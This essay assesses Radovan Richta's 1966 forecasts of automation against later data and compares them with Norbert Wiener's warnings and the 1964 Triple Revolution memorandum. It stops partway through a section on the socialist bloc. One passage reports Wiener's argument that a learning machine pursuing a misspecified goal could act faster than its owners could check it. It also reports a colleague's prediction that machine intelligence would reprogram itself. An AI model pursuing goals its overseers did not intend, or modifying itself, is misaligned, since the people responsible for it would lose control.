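# Radovan Richta as an early forecaster of automation and its social consequences

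## Richta's 1966 report and its theory of automation

Radovan Richta (1924–1983) was a Czech philosopher and sociologist. In 1966 he and his colleagues at the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences published *Civilizace na rozcestí* ("Civilization at the Crossroads"), a report on how automation would change work, education and daily life. They called this change the scientific and technological revolution, in which science and automatic systems would replace simple human labour as the main source of production. Czechoslovakia was then a one-party communist state with a centrally planned economy, and the report was as much a work of Marxist theory as a forecast. It included dates and numbers that can now be checked.

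### A commission from the Party

Richta was a Communist Party intellectual in good standing when he took up the subject of automation. He joined the Party in 1945, after a year of Nazi imprisonment in the Small Fortress at Terezín for his part in the resistance, and later helped edit its weekly and daily papers. Michael Voříšek's 2018 encyclopedia entry on Monoskop, *Radovan Richta*, reports that prison badly damaged his health and that he spent 1958 to 1964 in a tuberculosis sanatorium. Two short books on technology and communism date from that stay and contain the core of the later report.

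The Party's Central Committee wanted the study for the 1966 Party congress. The economy had stalled, and the leadership was looking for a new source of growth and a replacement for Stalinist doctrine. Work began in the spring of 1965 with about twenty people, and the team later grew to about sixty, including economists, sociologists, psychologists, engineers, doctors and architects. Members wrote background studies in their own fields and debated them together, but each had final say over their own text. Richta wrote most of the joint report. The team finished a first manuscript by November.

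In a 2020 essay for Public Seminar, Lukáš Likavčan and Benjamin Peters call Richta's report a popular sensation in Czechoslovakia and count translations into eleven languages within a decade; Voříšek counts at least twelve. The Party made the scientific and technological revolution official doctrine at the 1966 congress, and the state gave Richta its Klement Gottwald prize a year later. A series of television debates, *Six Urgent Disputations*, followed. In one scene, with an automated pretzel factory as the backdrop, "cybernetic machines" drew up state budgets and suggested life partners to citizens.

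Foreign reviewers liked the method better than the conclusion. In 1969 a Czech journal reprinted a selection of their responses as *Zahraniční ohlasy na práci mezioborového týmu pro výzkum společenských a lidských souvislostí* ("Foreign responses to the work of the interdisciplinary team"), with a commentary signed J. F. and P. M. Nearly everyone praised the mix of disciplines and the seriousness of the argument. A Soviet reviewer, V. D. Skarzhinskaya, welcomed the book as an important step forward for Marxism. Western critics mostly accepted the account of technology but rejected the claim that tied it to communism, which they called unsupported and ideological. A Danish Social Democrat instead expected technical necessity to make capitalism and socialism converge. Some left-wing critics called the technological revolution a myth, saying it was ordinary technical change under a grand name,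 and warned of rule by technocrats. J. F. and P. M. wrote to rebut these critics and sorted them by class allegiance, so their commentary is more reliable on what the objections were than on how strong they were.

After Soviet-led armies ended the Czechoslovak reform movement in August 1968, Richta sided with the new leadership. In 1970 he became head of a new Institute for Philosophy and Sociology, which rehired only some of the staff from the institutes the regime had just closed. Voříšek calls this a purge, which Richta's name helped present as continuity. By then Richta held that socialism had already won its contest with capitalism, so his forecasts are better taken from the 1966 text than from later restatements.

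### From mechanisation to automation

Richta's theory is easiest to follow in *Povaha a souvislosti vědeckotechnické revoluce* ("The nature and context of the scientific and technological revolution"), the long article that opened a special issue of the journal *Sociologický časopis* in April 1966. The article starts with the factory. Richta argued that mechanisation breaks a craftsman's complicated job into simple operations, which machines take over one by one. Following Marx, he wrote that working machines first replaced the hand, steam engines then replaced muscle, and belts, gears and electric transmission finally joined the machines into a single system, with the assembly line as its most advanced form. People were still needed to fill the gaps in this system by feeding, tending and adjusting the machinery, and their number grew as industry spread.

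Richta cited figures from the French sociologist Pierre Naville as evidence that workers' skill had declined. In the 1930s, 30 per cent of American workers had served a full apprenticeship, while in 1940 only 22 per cent had had more than a month's training. The fall looks suspiciously steep, because a month's training is a much easier standard to meet than a full apprenticeship, but Richta cared about the direction of the change.

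Under automation, a whole production process regulates itself and people move out of it. Automation starts most naturally with a continuous flow rather than a single machine, so Richta looked for it first in power stations, oil refineries, rolling mills, cement and paper works, and routine bookkeeping. Where production still stopped and started, as in much engineering, he expected only partial automation until the process changed.

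He saw the change coming in three stages:

1. Sensors, or "artificial senses", replace the person who operates a machine. Somebody still has to set the machine up each time.
2. Feedback control spreads through the whole system of machines. The equipment checks its own results and corrects its own settings, and people work at a control panel or write the programs.
3. A computer directs an entire plant. Most of the workforce moves out of production altogether, into research, design and technical preparation.

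Computers were only one route. Richta used the phrase "automatic principle" broadly, for any process that runs by itself under human direction, and he counted chemical, biological and nuclear processes as well. A chemical reaction can give a material the wanted properties from within, where a workshop would need several rounds of cutting and shaping. He reported that many large petrochemical plants were already 80 to 90 per cent automated and that some sulphuric acid works had only one or two people in direct production. For the same reason he thought "cybernetic revolution", a label he took from the American *Triple Revolution* memorandum of 1964, covered only part of the change. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things.)

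Richta drew conclusions about a whole economy from these early plants, though he knew they were exceptions. He wrote that even in the most advanced countries, automation covered no more than a few per cent of productive capacity; the usual figure for the United States was 6 to 8 per cent.

A staffing model by the Czech economist J. Auerhan, which Richta reproduced, puts the contrast between mechanisation and automation in numbers. It gives the share of the workforce, in per cent, that each kind of production requires:

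| Kind of production | Unskilled and semi-skilled | Apprenticed | Secondary education | University education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of general-purpose machines | 35 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| Mechanised lines | 57 | 33 | 8 | 2 |
| Automatic system | 0 | 0–40 | 40–60 | 20–40 |

A country that moves from the first row to the second needs more unskilled workers, but it needs none if it goes on to the third. This is largely why Richta was hostile to half-measures. A planner who stops at mechanised lines makes work worse and gains little of what automation offers.

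Richta thought the process would not stop there because people compare poorly with equipment at simple labour. A human worker delivers barely 20 watts, takes at least a tenth of a second to react and has a poor memory for mechanical detail. People far surpass machines only in perception, creative power and the capacity to improve, so beyond some point, using them for simple labour wastes their abilities. If machines could do the creative work too, the people leaving the factory would have no obvious place to go. Richta had read of proposals for machines that learn and improve themselves, but he welcomed them as the high point of automation, automata making automata, and did not treat them as competitors for the researcher's job. His colleague Miloslav Král went further, predicting, according to the Public Seminar essay, that machine intelligence would one day outpace human intelligence and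 reprogram itself.

### Science, people and factories

Richta adopted the idea of a scientific and technological revolution from earlier thinkers. Likavčan and Peters trace it to J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist historian of science, who formulated it in 1954. Monoskop also gives some credit to Victor Perlo, another Western Marxist. Both drew on Marx, who had expected industry to become applied science. Richta credited Auerhan with recognizing, in a 1959 book, that automation was a new stage of technology rather than an addition to the old one. Richta's own contribution was more in economics, where he made an argument about what a country should spend its money on.

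In Richta's theory, output in an industrial economy grows when the country builds more factories and puts more people in them. People contribute to growth only as additional labour, so schooling or leisure beyond the minimum is a cost. Once output depends mainly on new technology, science becomes the main productive force. Unlike a machine, a discovery does not wear out with use. Using it tends to produce further discoveries, so the gains build on one another. Because discoveries depend on how many people have the education, health, free time and interest to make and apply them, spending on people then raises production more than spending on another factory.

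Richta thought "investment in people" became a better choice than building factories only above a certain level of development. In a poor country, money for such investment goes to unmet everyday needs and adds little to invention. He called the threshold a nodal line and believed that Czechoslovakia had reached it, but he never said how to locate such a line in advance.

Richta took his evidence mostly from American economists. Robert Solow had found that technical progress explained far more of American growth than added capital did. From Edward Denison's 1962 work, Richta concluded that money spent on education raised national income twice as much as money spent on expanding production, and money spent on research three to four times as much. He added a Soviet estimate that an average scientist saved the labour of about 36 workers a year. This evidence is not conclusive, because Solow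 attributed to technical progress whatever growth capital and labour did not explain, and the average return on past research is a weak guide to the return on further research. Still, Richta's broad claim was a reasonable reading of the best work then available, although it was a little awkward for him that this work described a capitalist country.

Richta used the argument to judge his own government. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had said that science should grow faster than technology, and technology faster than heavy industry. Czechoslovakia had done the reverse between 1955 and 1962. On an index where 1955 equals 100, investment rose to 261 in industrial buildings, 232 in industrial machinery and 224 in science and research.

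### The timetable and the socialist condition

Richta expected the scientific and technological revolution to become the dominant force in the advanced countries within two decades, by about 1986, and to create a new basis for human life by the end of the century. He used this timeline for his more exact forecasts about jobs, schooling, the size of the scientific workforce and working hours.

Richta's timetable applied only if the revolution found "favourable social ground", which for him meant socialism. He argued that only a society on its way to communism could automate the whole of production.

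His main reason was that a firm gains an advantage from replacing workers with machines only until all its competitors have done the same. After that, capitalists as a class have fewer workers from whose labour to draw a profit. Capital as a whole, he wrote, cannot exist without workers. He expected capitalist economies to keep compensating by drawing people into new industries, offices and services, and expected displacement in those economies to appear as unemployment. His second reason, which does not depend on Marx's theory of value, was that a company can own a machine but has trouble keeping a discovery to itself, so it earns too little from research to pay for as much as society needs. Richta pointed out that in 1963 the American government financed almost 70 per cent of the country's research and development.

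The second argument has aged better, and most economists would accept some version of it. But it supports public funding of research, which capitalist governments were already providing. Richta saw this difficulty and conceded that many discoveries and inventions were appearing first in capitalist countries. He attributed this to state intervention, the war and competition with the socialist bloc. He maintained that capitalism could accept automation in single plants and even in whole industries, but not a change in the nature of work across society. He thought collisions were inevitable past some critical point, which he did not date.

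Richta was blunt about how far the socialist countries lagged behind. Labour productivity in the advanced ones was between a third and a half of the American level, and at current rates they would need at least another 20 to 30 years to overtake the United States. In Czechoslovakia, output per worker in industry, farming and construction grew by 8.2 per cent in 1955 but only 0.4 per cent in 1962, and it fell by 2.3 per cent in 1963. Relative to its size, the country had one-fiftieth as many computers as the United States. About 1.5 million people worked at moving materials, and it took four of them to do what one person could do with modern equipment.

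Richta blamed management by command. Planners rewarded gross output, so firms hoarded unskilled workers and had an interest in wasting materials, and people lower down gained little by proposing anything new. He called socialism's undeveloped economic structure the most serious problem facing the scientific and technological revolution. He wanted real prices and incentives, including an interest in profit, and room for individual initiative.

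So a country had to be socialist and also had to reform. This condition makes the forecast hard to refute in the East, since anyone could blame a failure there on missing reforms. The claim about the West is easier to refute, because it would be wrong if capitalist countries carried automation through without the conflicts Richta expected.

### Nuclear power, synthetic materials and a rule for scoring

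Richta also made forecasts about energy. Electricity output was more than doubling every ten years in the United States and more than tripling in the Soviet Union, and he estimated that at this pace the traditional fuels would run out within 20 to 30 years. He expected nuclear power to fill the gap with cheap and practically unlimited energy. As an early sign of this, he cited an American programme to increase nuclear capacity seventyfold by 1970, to more than a sixth of the country's generating capacity.

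The actual share in 1970 was about 2 per cent. Nuclear plants did supply roughly a fifth of American electricity by 2000, but growth in demand had slowed long before then, and coal, oil and gas had not run out.

Richta's forecast for materials was more accurate, though its date was too early. World output of plastics was doubling every five to six years, and he calculated that at this rate the output of synthetic materials would, by the end of the century, be comparable to the steel output of the mid-1960s. By weight, plastics output had reached about half that level in 2000 and matched it some two decades later.

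To assess each remaining forecast, one needs to know what Richta predicted, for what year and on what condition, and whether any number was his own or one he repeated, as with the American nuclear programme. The direction, size and date need separate judgements, because a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" would lose most of this detail. Where a condition was never met, the outcome in that country counts neither for nor against him, unless the predicted change happened anyway. In that case, he was right about the change but wrong to think it required socialism.

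## The American warnings: Norbert Wiener and the Triple Revolution memorandum

Richta expected automation to free people for better work, provided they lived under the right social system. Two American forecasts considered much the same technology and predicted that it would soon cause mass unemployment. One came from Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics. The other was *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum that a committee of economists, scientists and activists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. Both forecasts concerned the near future, so the American record up to the mid-1970s is a fair test of them.

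### A factory without employees

In 1949 a large industrial company asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control equipment. He refused to advise it and on 13 August wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. In the letter, later reprinted as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he told the union what he would have told the company.

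His technical advice was to build a small, cheap, fast computer. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments would feed it readings as numbers. Its output would turn shafts and move other equipment, and sensors would send back the results so that the computer could correct itself. Engineers would fit it to a particular factory by programming it, then called "taping". Since the same machine would suit many factories, manufacturers could mass-produce it. Wiener thought this would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", and gave the car assembly line as his example.

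In 1949, Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years. War could cut that to two years, because industry would have to replace workers who had joined the forces with machines. Time magazine reported that he told a dinner of managers soon afterwards that the machines would keep those jobs after the war.

Wiener told Reuther that the union could either make the machines itself and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea altogether. He offered to support either course without pay, but warned that his silence would achieve nothing, since other engineers would soon have the same idea. He compared the machines to slaves, saying that anyone who competes with slave labour, human or mechanical, has to accept the conditions of slaves.

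In 1949 Wiener wrote at least three drafts of an essay for the New York Times, *The Machine Age*. He argued that the new machines could make a routine factory worker not worth hiring at any wage. The newspaper did not print extracts until 2013.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his book for general readers, Wiener extended the warning to offices. He wrote in the revised edition of 1954 that earlier machines had replaced muscle, but the new ones would replace "all labor performing judgments of a low level". Cost figures would go straight from the assembly line into a computer, which would do most of the clerical work and leave people to handle only the unusual letters. He thought price would be no obstacle, because a factory could make do with a computer costing a few thousand dollars, even though the largest then cost hundreds of thousands. He exempted the corner grocery and the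 corner garage, which were too small to afford the equipment or did work too varied to program.

Wiener expected a depression that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", partly because he thought businessmen would buy whatever was immediately profitable and get out before the crash reached them. He admitted he was no expert on the economics of timing, but again roughly estimated ten to twenty years. By 1954 he had met managers who took the danger seriously, and he said he was less pessimistic.

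Not everyone at the dinner that Time reported agreed with Wiener. A vice-president of Remington Rand described the company's UNIVAC computer, which could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, but he said that people had always accepted new tools gradually. Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, estimated that intelligent machines would replace about 7.5 million workers in ten years. The vice-president was closer, since American manufacturing employed more people in 1960 than in 1950.

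Wiener also had a worry that had little to do with jobs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*, he discussed machines that learn. His main example was a draughts program. It chose moves by weighting factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and it reviewed earlier games to find the weights that best matched winning play. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

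Wiener concluded that people could lose control of a machine they had built, because it might act faster than they could understand what it was doing. If a bottle factory's program simply maximised output, the owner could go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before noticing the mistake. A machine that learned strategy from war games might sacrifice the country to win on points. People therefore had to make sure that the goal they gave a machine was what they actually wanted, not just something that resembled it. The job figures of the 1960s have no bearing on this argument, because it does not depend on any forecast of unemployment.

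### The memorandum to President Johnson

Twenty-six people signed the covering letter of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964). They included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the student leaders Todd Gitlin and Tom Hayden, the car-plant worker James Boggs, and Michael Harrington, who had written a well-known book on American poverty. Myrdal noted that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so".

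The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the American term for computers combined with self-regulating machines. Most of the text dealt with cybernation, arguing that machines would soon be able to produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer people. But Americans got their income, and with it their right to consume, mainly by holding a job. People who lost their jobs to machines had to live on small benefits and could not buy much, so firms produced less than they could, which cost other workers their jobs. The committee concluded that the main economic problem was now how to distribute goods, and that the link between jobs and income was holding back production.

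As evidence, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution pointed out that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent so far in the 1960s, and was about 15 per cent among teenagers and 30 per cent among Black teenagers. Counting people who had given up looking, the committee estimated that over 8 million people without jobs wanted work, twice the official figure. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962.

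Some of this evidence was weak. Three years of fast productivity growth is a short run, particularly just after a recession, when productivity usually recovers. The years 1957 to 1962 include two recessions, and the committee did not explain how it separated jobs created by private industry's own efforts from those that depended on government orders. It also cited the income share of the poorest fifth of Americans as a sign that a permanently depressed class was developing, but that share had barely changed, from 4.9 per cent in 1944 to 4.7 per cent in 1963.

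The committee's central demand was a guaranteed income, meaning a payment to everyone as a right, whether or not they had a job. It would replace the existing "patchwork" of unemployment insurance and relief. The memorandum gave no amount and no estimate of the cost. There was more detail in a nine-point programme for the transition, which included:

- training an extra 100,000 teachers a year;
- spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, with 150,000 to 200,000 jobs for each billion;
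- building 700,000 to 1 million low-cost homes a year;
- changing the tax system to redistribute income, with more use of an excess profits tax;
- having trade unions organise the unemployed and bargain for them;
- using government licences to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation.

Two signatories, Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald, disagreed with this programme. They held that machines would also take any new conventional jobs, while people turned to new kinds of "work" and leisure. They thought public works and similar schemes suited an economy of scarcity and would do little to move the country to abundance. Their position was more consistent with the committee's premise, since if machines were about to do nearly everything, they could also build dams and houses. The other signatories partly conceded this when they wrote that presenting such spending as a route to full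 employment would be deceptive.

The White House replied on 6 April. An assistant special counsel thanked the committee, promised "thoughtful consideration" and pointed to Johnson's war on poverty. He added that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

### The 1966 commission and the following decade

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, and the commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. Its fourteen members included Reuther, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM. Richta used Solow's work, and Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers. The first chapter happens to open with Richta's term, calling it almost a commonplace that the world was going through "a scientific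 and technological revolution". The members were not persuaded of this, and they rejected the "extreme view" that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete.

The commission's main evidence was output per hour. In the private economy, this had grown by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, the growth rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commission accepted that change had become faster but found no sharp break. Frank Lynn's study for the commission, which covered 20 major innovations, suggested that the typical time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. Any discovery likely to have a large effect by 1975 should therefore already have been visible in 1966.

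The commission also explained unemployment differently. Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the labour force and productivity combined, less any fall in working hours. The commission expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9 per cent a year over the next five years. If productivity across the whole economy grew by 2.8 per cent a year and hours fell by 0.3 per cent, output would have to grow by about 4.4 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. Output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960, growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965. The commission therefore blamed the earlier unemployment on weak demand, which it thought tax cuts and public spending could remedy. In its view, technology determined which workers lost their jobs,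 but demand largely determined how many were out of work and for how long.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress made bolder recommendations than this diagnosis might suggest. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, and it proposed an income floor for families, extra schooling for disadvantaged children and a national computer system to match people with jobs. The Ad Hoc Committee had asked for some similar measures, but it wanted to replace the link between jobs and income, which the commission meant to repair. Reuther, whom Wiener had tried to alarm in 1949, signed the commission's report, which stated that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". He and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency, but they supported its analysis.

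Events over the next few years mostly supported the commission's view. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the annual unemployment rate fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, its lowest since the Korean War. That was also the last year of the range Wiener gave in his letter. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had thought that if cybernation spread to services, the private sector would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. Private employers added about 15 million jobs between 1964 and 1974.

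Unemployment did return, reaching 8.5 per cent in 1975 after the oil shock and a deep recession, but automation was contributing less to output than before. Technological unemployment, in which machines replace workers faster than new work appears, should come with rapid growth in output per hour. The committee had expected that growth to accelerate, but it slowed from a little under 3 per cent a year outside farming between the late 1940s and 1973 to just over 1 per cent for the rest of the 1970s.

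In his 1973 book *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society*, Bell gave a harsher verdict than the report he had signed. He wrote that the spectacular jump in productivity had never come, and he dismissed the completely automated economy as a social-science fiction of the early 1960s. This was a fair judgement on the committee's timetable, but it does not settle what would happen if machines able to do most work arrived later.

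### What a defender can still answer

The best defence of the committee is that war held unemployment down. It had written that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, which took 10 per cent of national output and directly employed 6 to 8 million people. During the Vietnam War, military orders grew again and the armed forces took in several hundred thousand more people. Unemployment fell below 4 per cent only in those years. From 1970 to 1973, as the war wound down, it was between 4.9 and 5.9 per cent, close to the level the committee had called excessive.

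This is partly true, but most of the fall in unemployment came before most of the military build-up. The rate was already down to about 4 per cent at the end of 1965, after the tax cuts. The argument also supports the commission's main point, because if government orders could put people back to work, machines had not made them unemployable.

The committee was partly right about Black workers. It wrote that their unemployment could not be expected to fall substantially, but the rate for nonwhite workers, most of whom were Black, dropped from 9.6 per cent in 1964 to 6.4 per cent in 1969. Even in that boom, the nonwhite rate was twice the white rate of 3.1 per cent, and by 1975 it was about 14 per cent. Howard Bowen, chairman of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, described in his introduction how farm machinery had driven Black families off the land and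 into the cities just as less skilled factory work was disappearing. Factories had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War.

Machines therefore did real damage to a particular group, but they were probably not the whole explanation. By the committee's own figures, Black unemployment was regularly more than double white unemployment at every level of education and in every occupation. Discrimination explains this pattern better than cybernation does, because if lack of skill were the main cause, the gap should have shrunk among people with the same schooling and the same kind of job.

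The committee had also warned that official unemployment figures exclude people who stop looking for work. Among men aged 25 to 54, the share working or seeking work fell from about 97 per cent in 1964 to about 94 per cent in 1975. The share for all adults rose because so many women took jobs, so the economy as a whole was not running out of work, though it may have been for some men.

The forum post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* calls Wiener's prediction naive because he ignored the ways in which an economy adjusts. It borrows an example from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units produce ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, some people move to making buns, everyone still has a job, and the same 30 units produce fifteen of each.

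One commenter replied that Wiener had a more capable machine in mind. If a machine can do any job an average person can, and costs less than that person needs to live on, it can also make the buns. I think the commenter's logic and the post's dates are both right.

Wiener's forecast for ordinary conditions was wrong about timing. Factories without employees and a depression caused by automation had not arrived by 1969, or by 1974, the latest date that the 1954 edition allows. His two-year forecast for wartime was never tested. In his book, it depended on a war with a major power such as Russia, on a scale that would strip industry of workers, and the Korean War, which began ten months after his letter, did not meet that condition.

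### How the two warnings compare with Richta's forecast

Richta knew the American debate well. His 1966 article cites *The Triple Revolution* twice, the second time to support his claim that capitalism could not solve the problems of mass consumption. He also repeats Reuther's estimate that existing technology, if used without restriction, would eliminate 60 per cent of workers' labour in production within twenty years. He does not cite Wiener in the main text or its notes, although he relies on ideas about feedback that Wiener had made famous.

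Despite their different politics, Richta and the committee both wanted to speed up automation, trusted public planning to manage it, and expected people to move into teaching, research and care. But the committee thought Americans could break the link between jobs and income through democratic reform, while Richta thought capitalism depended on wage labour and could not give it up. He also allowed far more time for these changes, so the boom of the 1960s, which counts heavily against the committee, is little evidence for or against his forecast.

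| | Wiener | Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution | Richta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Cheap computers take over simple judgement, and employers buy them for quick profit | Cybernation needs fewer workers, while income still depends on jobs | Science and automatic systems replace simple labour |
| Timing | Ten to twenty years, or about two in a major war | Already under way in 1964 | Dominant by about 1986, a new basis for life by 2000 |
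| Main danger | A depression worse than the 1930s | A permanent jobless class in the midst of plenty | Conflict under capitalism, and stagnation under unreformed socialism |
| Remedy | Unions share in making the machines, and managers accept social duties | Guaranteed income, public works and democratic planning | Reformed socialism, full automation and investment in people |

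## How the forecasts about automation and jobs turned out

Richta's forecasts were for dates from 1975 to the end of the twentieth century, all of which have passed. A forecast figure he only repeated from an American or Soviet source is weaker evidence of his judgement than one he worked out himself.

### Computers and automatic lines

American users had about 20,000 computers in 1965. Richta repeated an estimate from Time magazine that they would have at least 75,000 by 1975, and that the computer would be a normal part of production by the end of the century. Gray's *Computers in the Federal Government* (1979) gives 104,000 for the end of 1972 and 207,100 for the end of 1975. The National Bureau of Standards' earlier compilation, *Computers in the Federal Government* (1977), gives over 190,000 for fiscal year 1975.

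Most of the growth came from minicomputers, small machines from product lines that started at $2,000 to $25,000. General-purpose computers, the larger machines that most people in 1965 would have meant by "computer", fell from 48 per cent of the total in 1972 to 18 per cent in 1977. Their number rose only from roughly 50,000 to 58,000, so the estimate was too high if it is taken to mean these machines alone. Wiener's forecast of small, cheap computers came closer to what happened.

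The forecast for 2000 was right, but computers did most of their early work in record-keeping rather than in factories. Time reported in 1971 that computers tracked almost every American bank cheque, booked nearly all scheduled airline seats and checked every federal tax return. By 2001 just over half of American workers used a computer at work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The Soviet target did much worse. Richta wrote that the Soviet Union had about 1,800 automatic shops and production lines and planned to have 35,000 by 1975, which required adding more than 3,000 a year. Even in 1981 to 1983, Soviet industry was making only about 860 sets of automatic and semi-automatic lines a year for engineering and metalworking. That figure leaves out lines for other industries, but the plan was almost certainly out of reach. Richta himself warned that people often called a machine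 "automatic" when it had only a few simple sensors, so any Soviet total is hard to interpret.

### Where people work

Richta's own forecast of employment by sector is the best one in the article. He expected that by the end of the century agriculture would employ a few per cent of workers, industry about 25 per cent and the non-productive sector about two thirds. In the statistics he used, the non-productive sector meant trade, services, administration, education, health and science. Transport and communications counted as production, so they must be subtracted from modern figures for "services" before those figures can be compared with his. His shares add up only if industry includes construction.

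The table gives approximate shares of employment in per cent, based on labour force surveys. Transport and communications make up the remainder.

| | Agriculture | Industry and construction | Non-productive sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richta's forecast for 2000 | a few | 25 | 67 |
| United States, 2000 | 2 | 23 | 69 |
| United States, 2023 | 2 | 19 | 73 |
| France, 2000 | 4 | 26 | 64 |
| France, 2023 | 3 | 19 | 72 |
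| Czechia, 2000 | 5 | 40 | 47 |
| Czechia, 2023 | 3 | 36 | 54 |
| Russia, 2000 | 14 | 28 | 49 |
| Russia, 2023 | 6 | 27 | 58 |

Richta's forecasts for the United States and France, made 34 years ahead, were within about three percentage points on every number. His forecasts for his own country were off by 15 points on industry and 20 on the non-productive sector, and Czechia has still not reached the structure he expected for 2000. Central planning is one reason, and another is that Czech factories became suppliers to German manufacturers after 1989.

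Richta's success in forecasting the American share is less impressive than it looks. By his figures, the non-productive share in the United States rose from 41 per cent in 1940 to 51 per cent in 1962, and extending that trend in a straight line gives 68 per cent for 2000. The French economist Jean Fourastié, whom Richta cites, had also been predicting a service economy since the late 1940s.

The same exercise is more revealing for the Soviet Union, where the share rose from 17 to 25 per cent over those years. Extending that trend in a straight line gives about 34 per cent in the late 1980s, which roughly matches official Soviet statistics regrouped by Richta's definition. He had expected socialism to speed up the change, but the share kept rising at about the same rate.

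### Occupations in production

Richta also predicted what the people left in production would do. In the automatic plants of the 1960s, more than half of the staff were setters, who prepare and adjust the machines, compared with about 5 per cent in mechanised production. Another 20 to 30 per cent were repairers, and more than 20 per cent were technicians and engineers. Richta thought the large number of setters was temporary, a result of equipment that was still unreliable. He expected setters, repairers and laboratory staff to outnumber other production workers within twenty years. He also expected most work connected with production to be at the level of an engineer or technician around the turn of the century.

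Neither forecast change happened on time in the United States. In 1986 the country had about 7.9 million machine operators, assemblers and inspectors, compared with 4.4 million mechanics and repairers, many of whom fixed cars rather than factory machines. American statistics did not consistently count setters as a separate group, but there were far too few of them to close the gap. In 2000 about seven in ten manufacturing employees were still production workers, while engineers, scientists and technicians together made up well under a fifth.

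Richta went wrong partly because he took the staffing of the most automated plants as a picture of the future workforce. The more automated a plant is, the fewer people it employs, and so the less it affects the average. If automatic plants made 80 per cent of a country's goods and needed a tenth as much labour per item as older ones, the older plants would still employ about 70 per cent of the workers. Automation can therefore account for most of a country's production long before most of its workers experience it in their jobs.

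Richta also claimed that automation would remove 80 to 90 per cent of existing manual work, though he gave no separate date for this. The number of production workers in American manufacturing has fallen by only about a third since the mid-1960s. But output per hour in manufacturing had at least tripled by the 2010s, so making a given quantity of goods took a third of the labour or less. Some of that gain came from imported parts and better products. Richta was right that automation would reduce manual work, and his figure was not far off if measured by the labour needed per unit of output, but he expected factory labour to disappear faster than it did.

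### Displacement and the growth of services

The boldest forecasts in the article were American. Besides Reuther's estimate of 60 per cent, Richta cited a "Subcommittee on Economic Stabilization", which thought that technology could remove 65 per cent of production work and about 60 per cent of office work within twenty years. These forecasts held only if existing technology could be used without restriction.

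By 1986 American manufacturing employed almost as many people as in 1966, and the number of clerical workers had grown from about 12 million to about 18 million. These figures do not strictly refute an estimate of what technology could do if nobody held it back. But cost, unreliable equipment and the trouble of reorganising a workplace limited automation, and a forecast that leaves them out is not much use for planning.

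Richta also repeated American press reports that technology was eliminating 1.5 to 2 million jobs a year. At that rate, 30 to 40 million jobs would have disappeared over twenty years. But total employment rose by about 37 million between 1966 and 1986, so if the reports were right, the economy must have created around 70 million jobs in that time.

Richta knew the standard argument, which economists called compensation theory, that machines destroy some jobs but the savings pay for others. He regarded it as an old idea that had become popular again because automation had so far affected few workers and growth in offices and services hid the job losses. He saw signs that trade, government offices and some services would soon cut jobs too.

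The theory works best when productivity grows unevenly. In an economy with 50 factory workers and 50 service workers, for example, the factories would need only 37 or 38 workers if their productivity doubled and people, now richer, bought 50% more goods. If the rest of the new income went on health care, schooling and meals out, where productivity had barely changed, the other factory workers could move into those services. American employment in private education and health care roughly quadrupled between 1966 and 2000. But the people who took these jobs were often not those who had lost factory jobs, and many displaced factory workers ended up with lower pay.

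Gray reports that in the American federal government's computer departments, the work of punching data onto cards fell by 29 per cent between 1967 and 1977, while programming grew by 28 per cent and services and support by 31 per cent. Total labour in these departments rose by 15 per cent, although the number of computers in general administrative use rose by 60 per cent.

Richta forecast that two thirds of workers would be in the non-productive sector by 2000, which required that sector to keep absorbing workers. He correctly named science, schools and health care as growing fields. But he denied that a capitalist economy could manage this shift without mass unemployment, and on that point the theory he dismissed was more accurate.

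### The socialist condition

The two blocs competed for another 23 years after Richta's article, long enough to partly test his claim that only a reformed socialism could complete the shift to automation.

At first, the East seemed to have a chance of keeping up with the West. In the appendix to his article, Richta put Czechoslovak industrial productivity growth at about 4.3 per cent a year from 1953 to 1963, slightly faster than in the United States and Britain but slower than the 5 to 6 per cent in West Germany and France.

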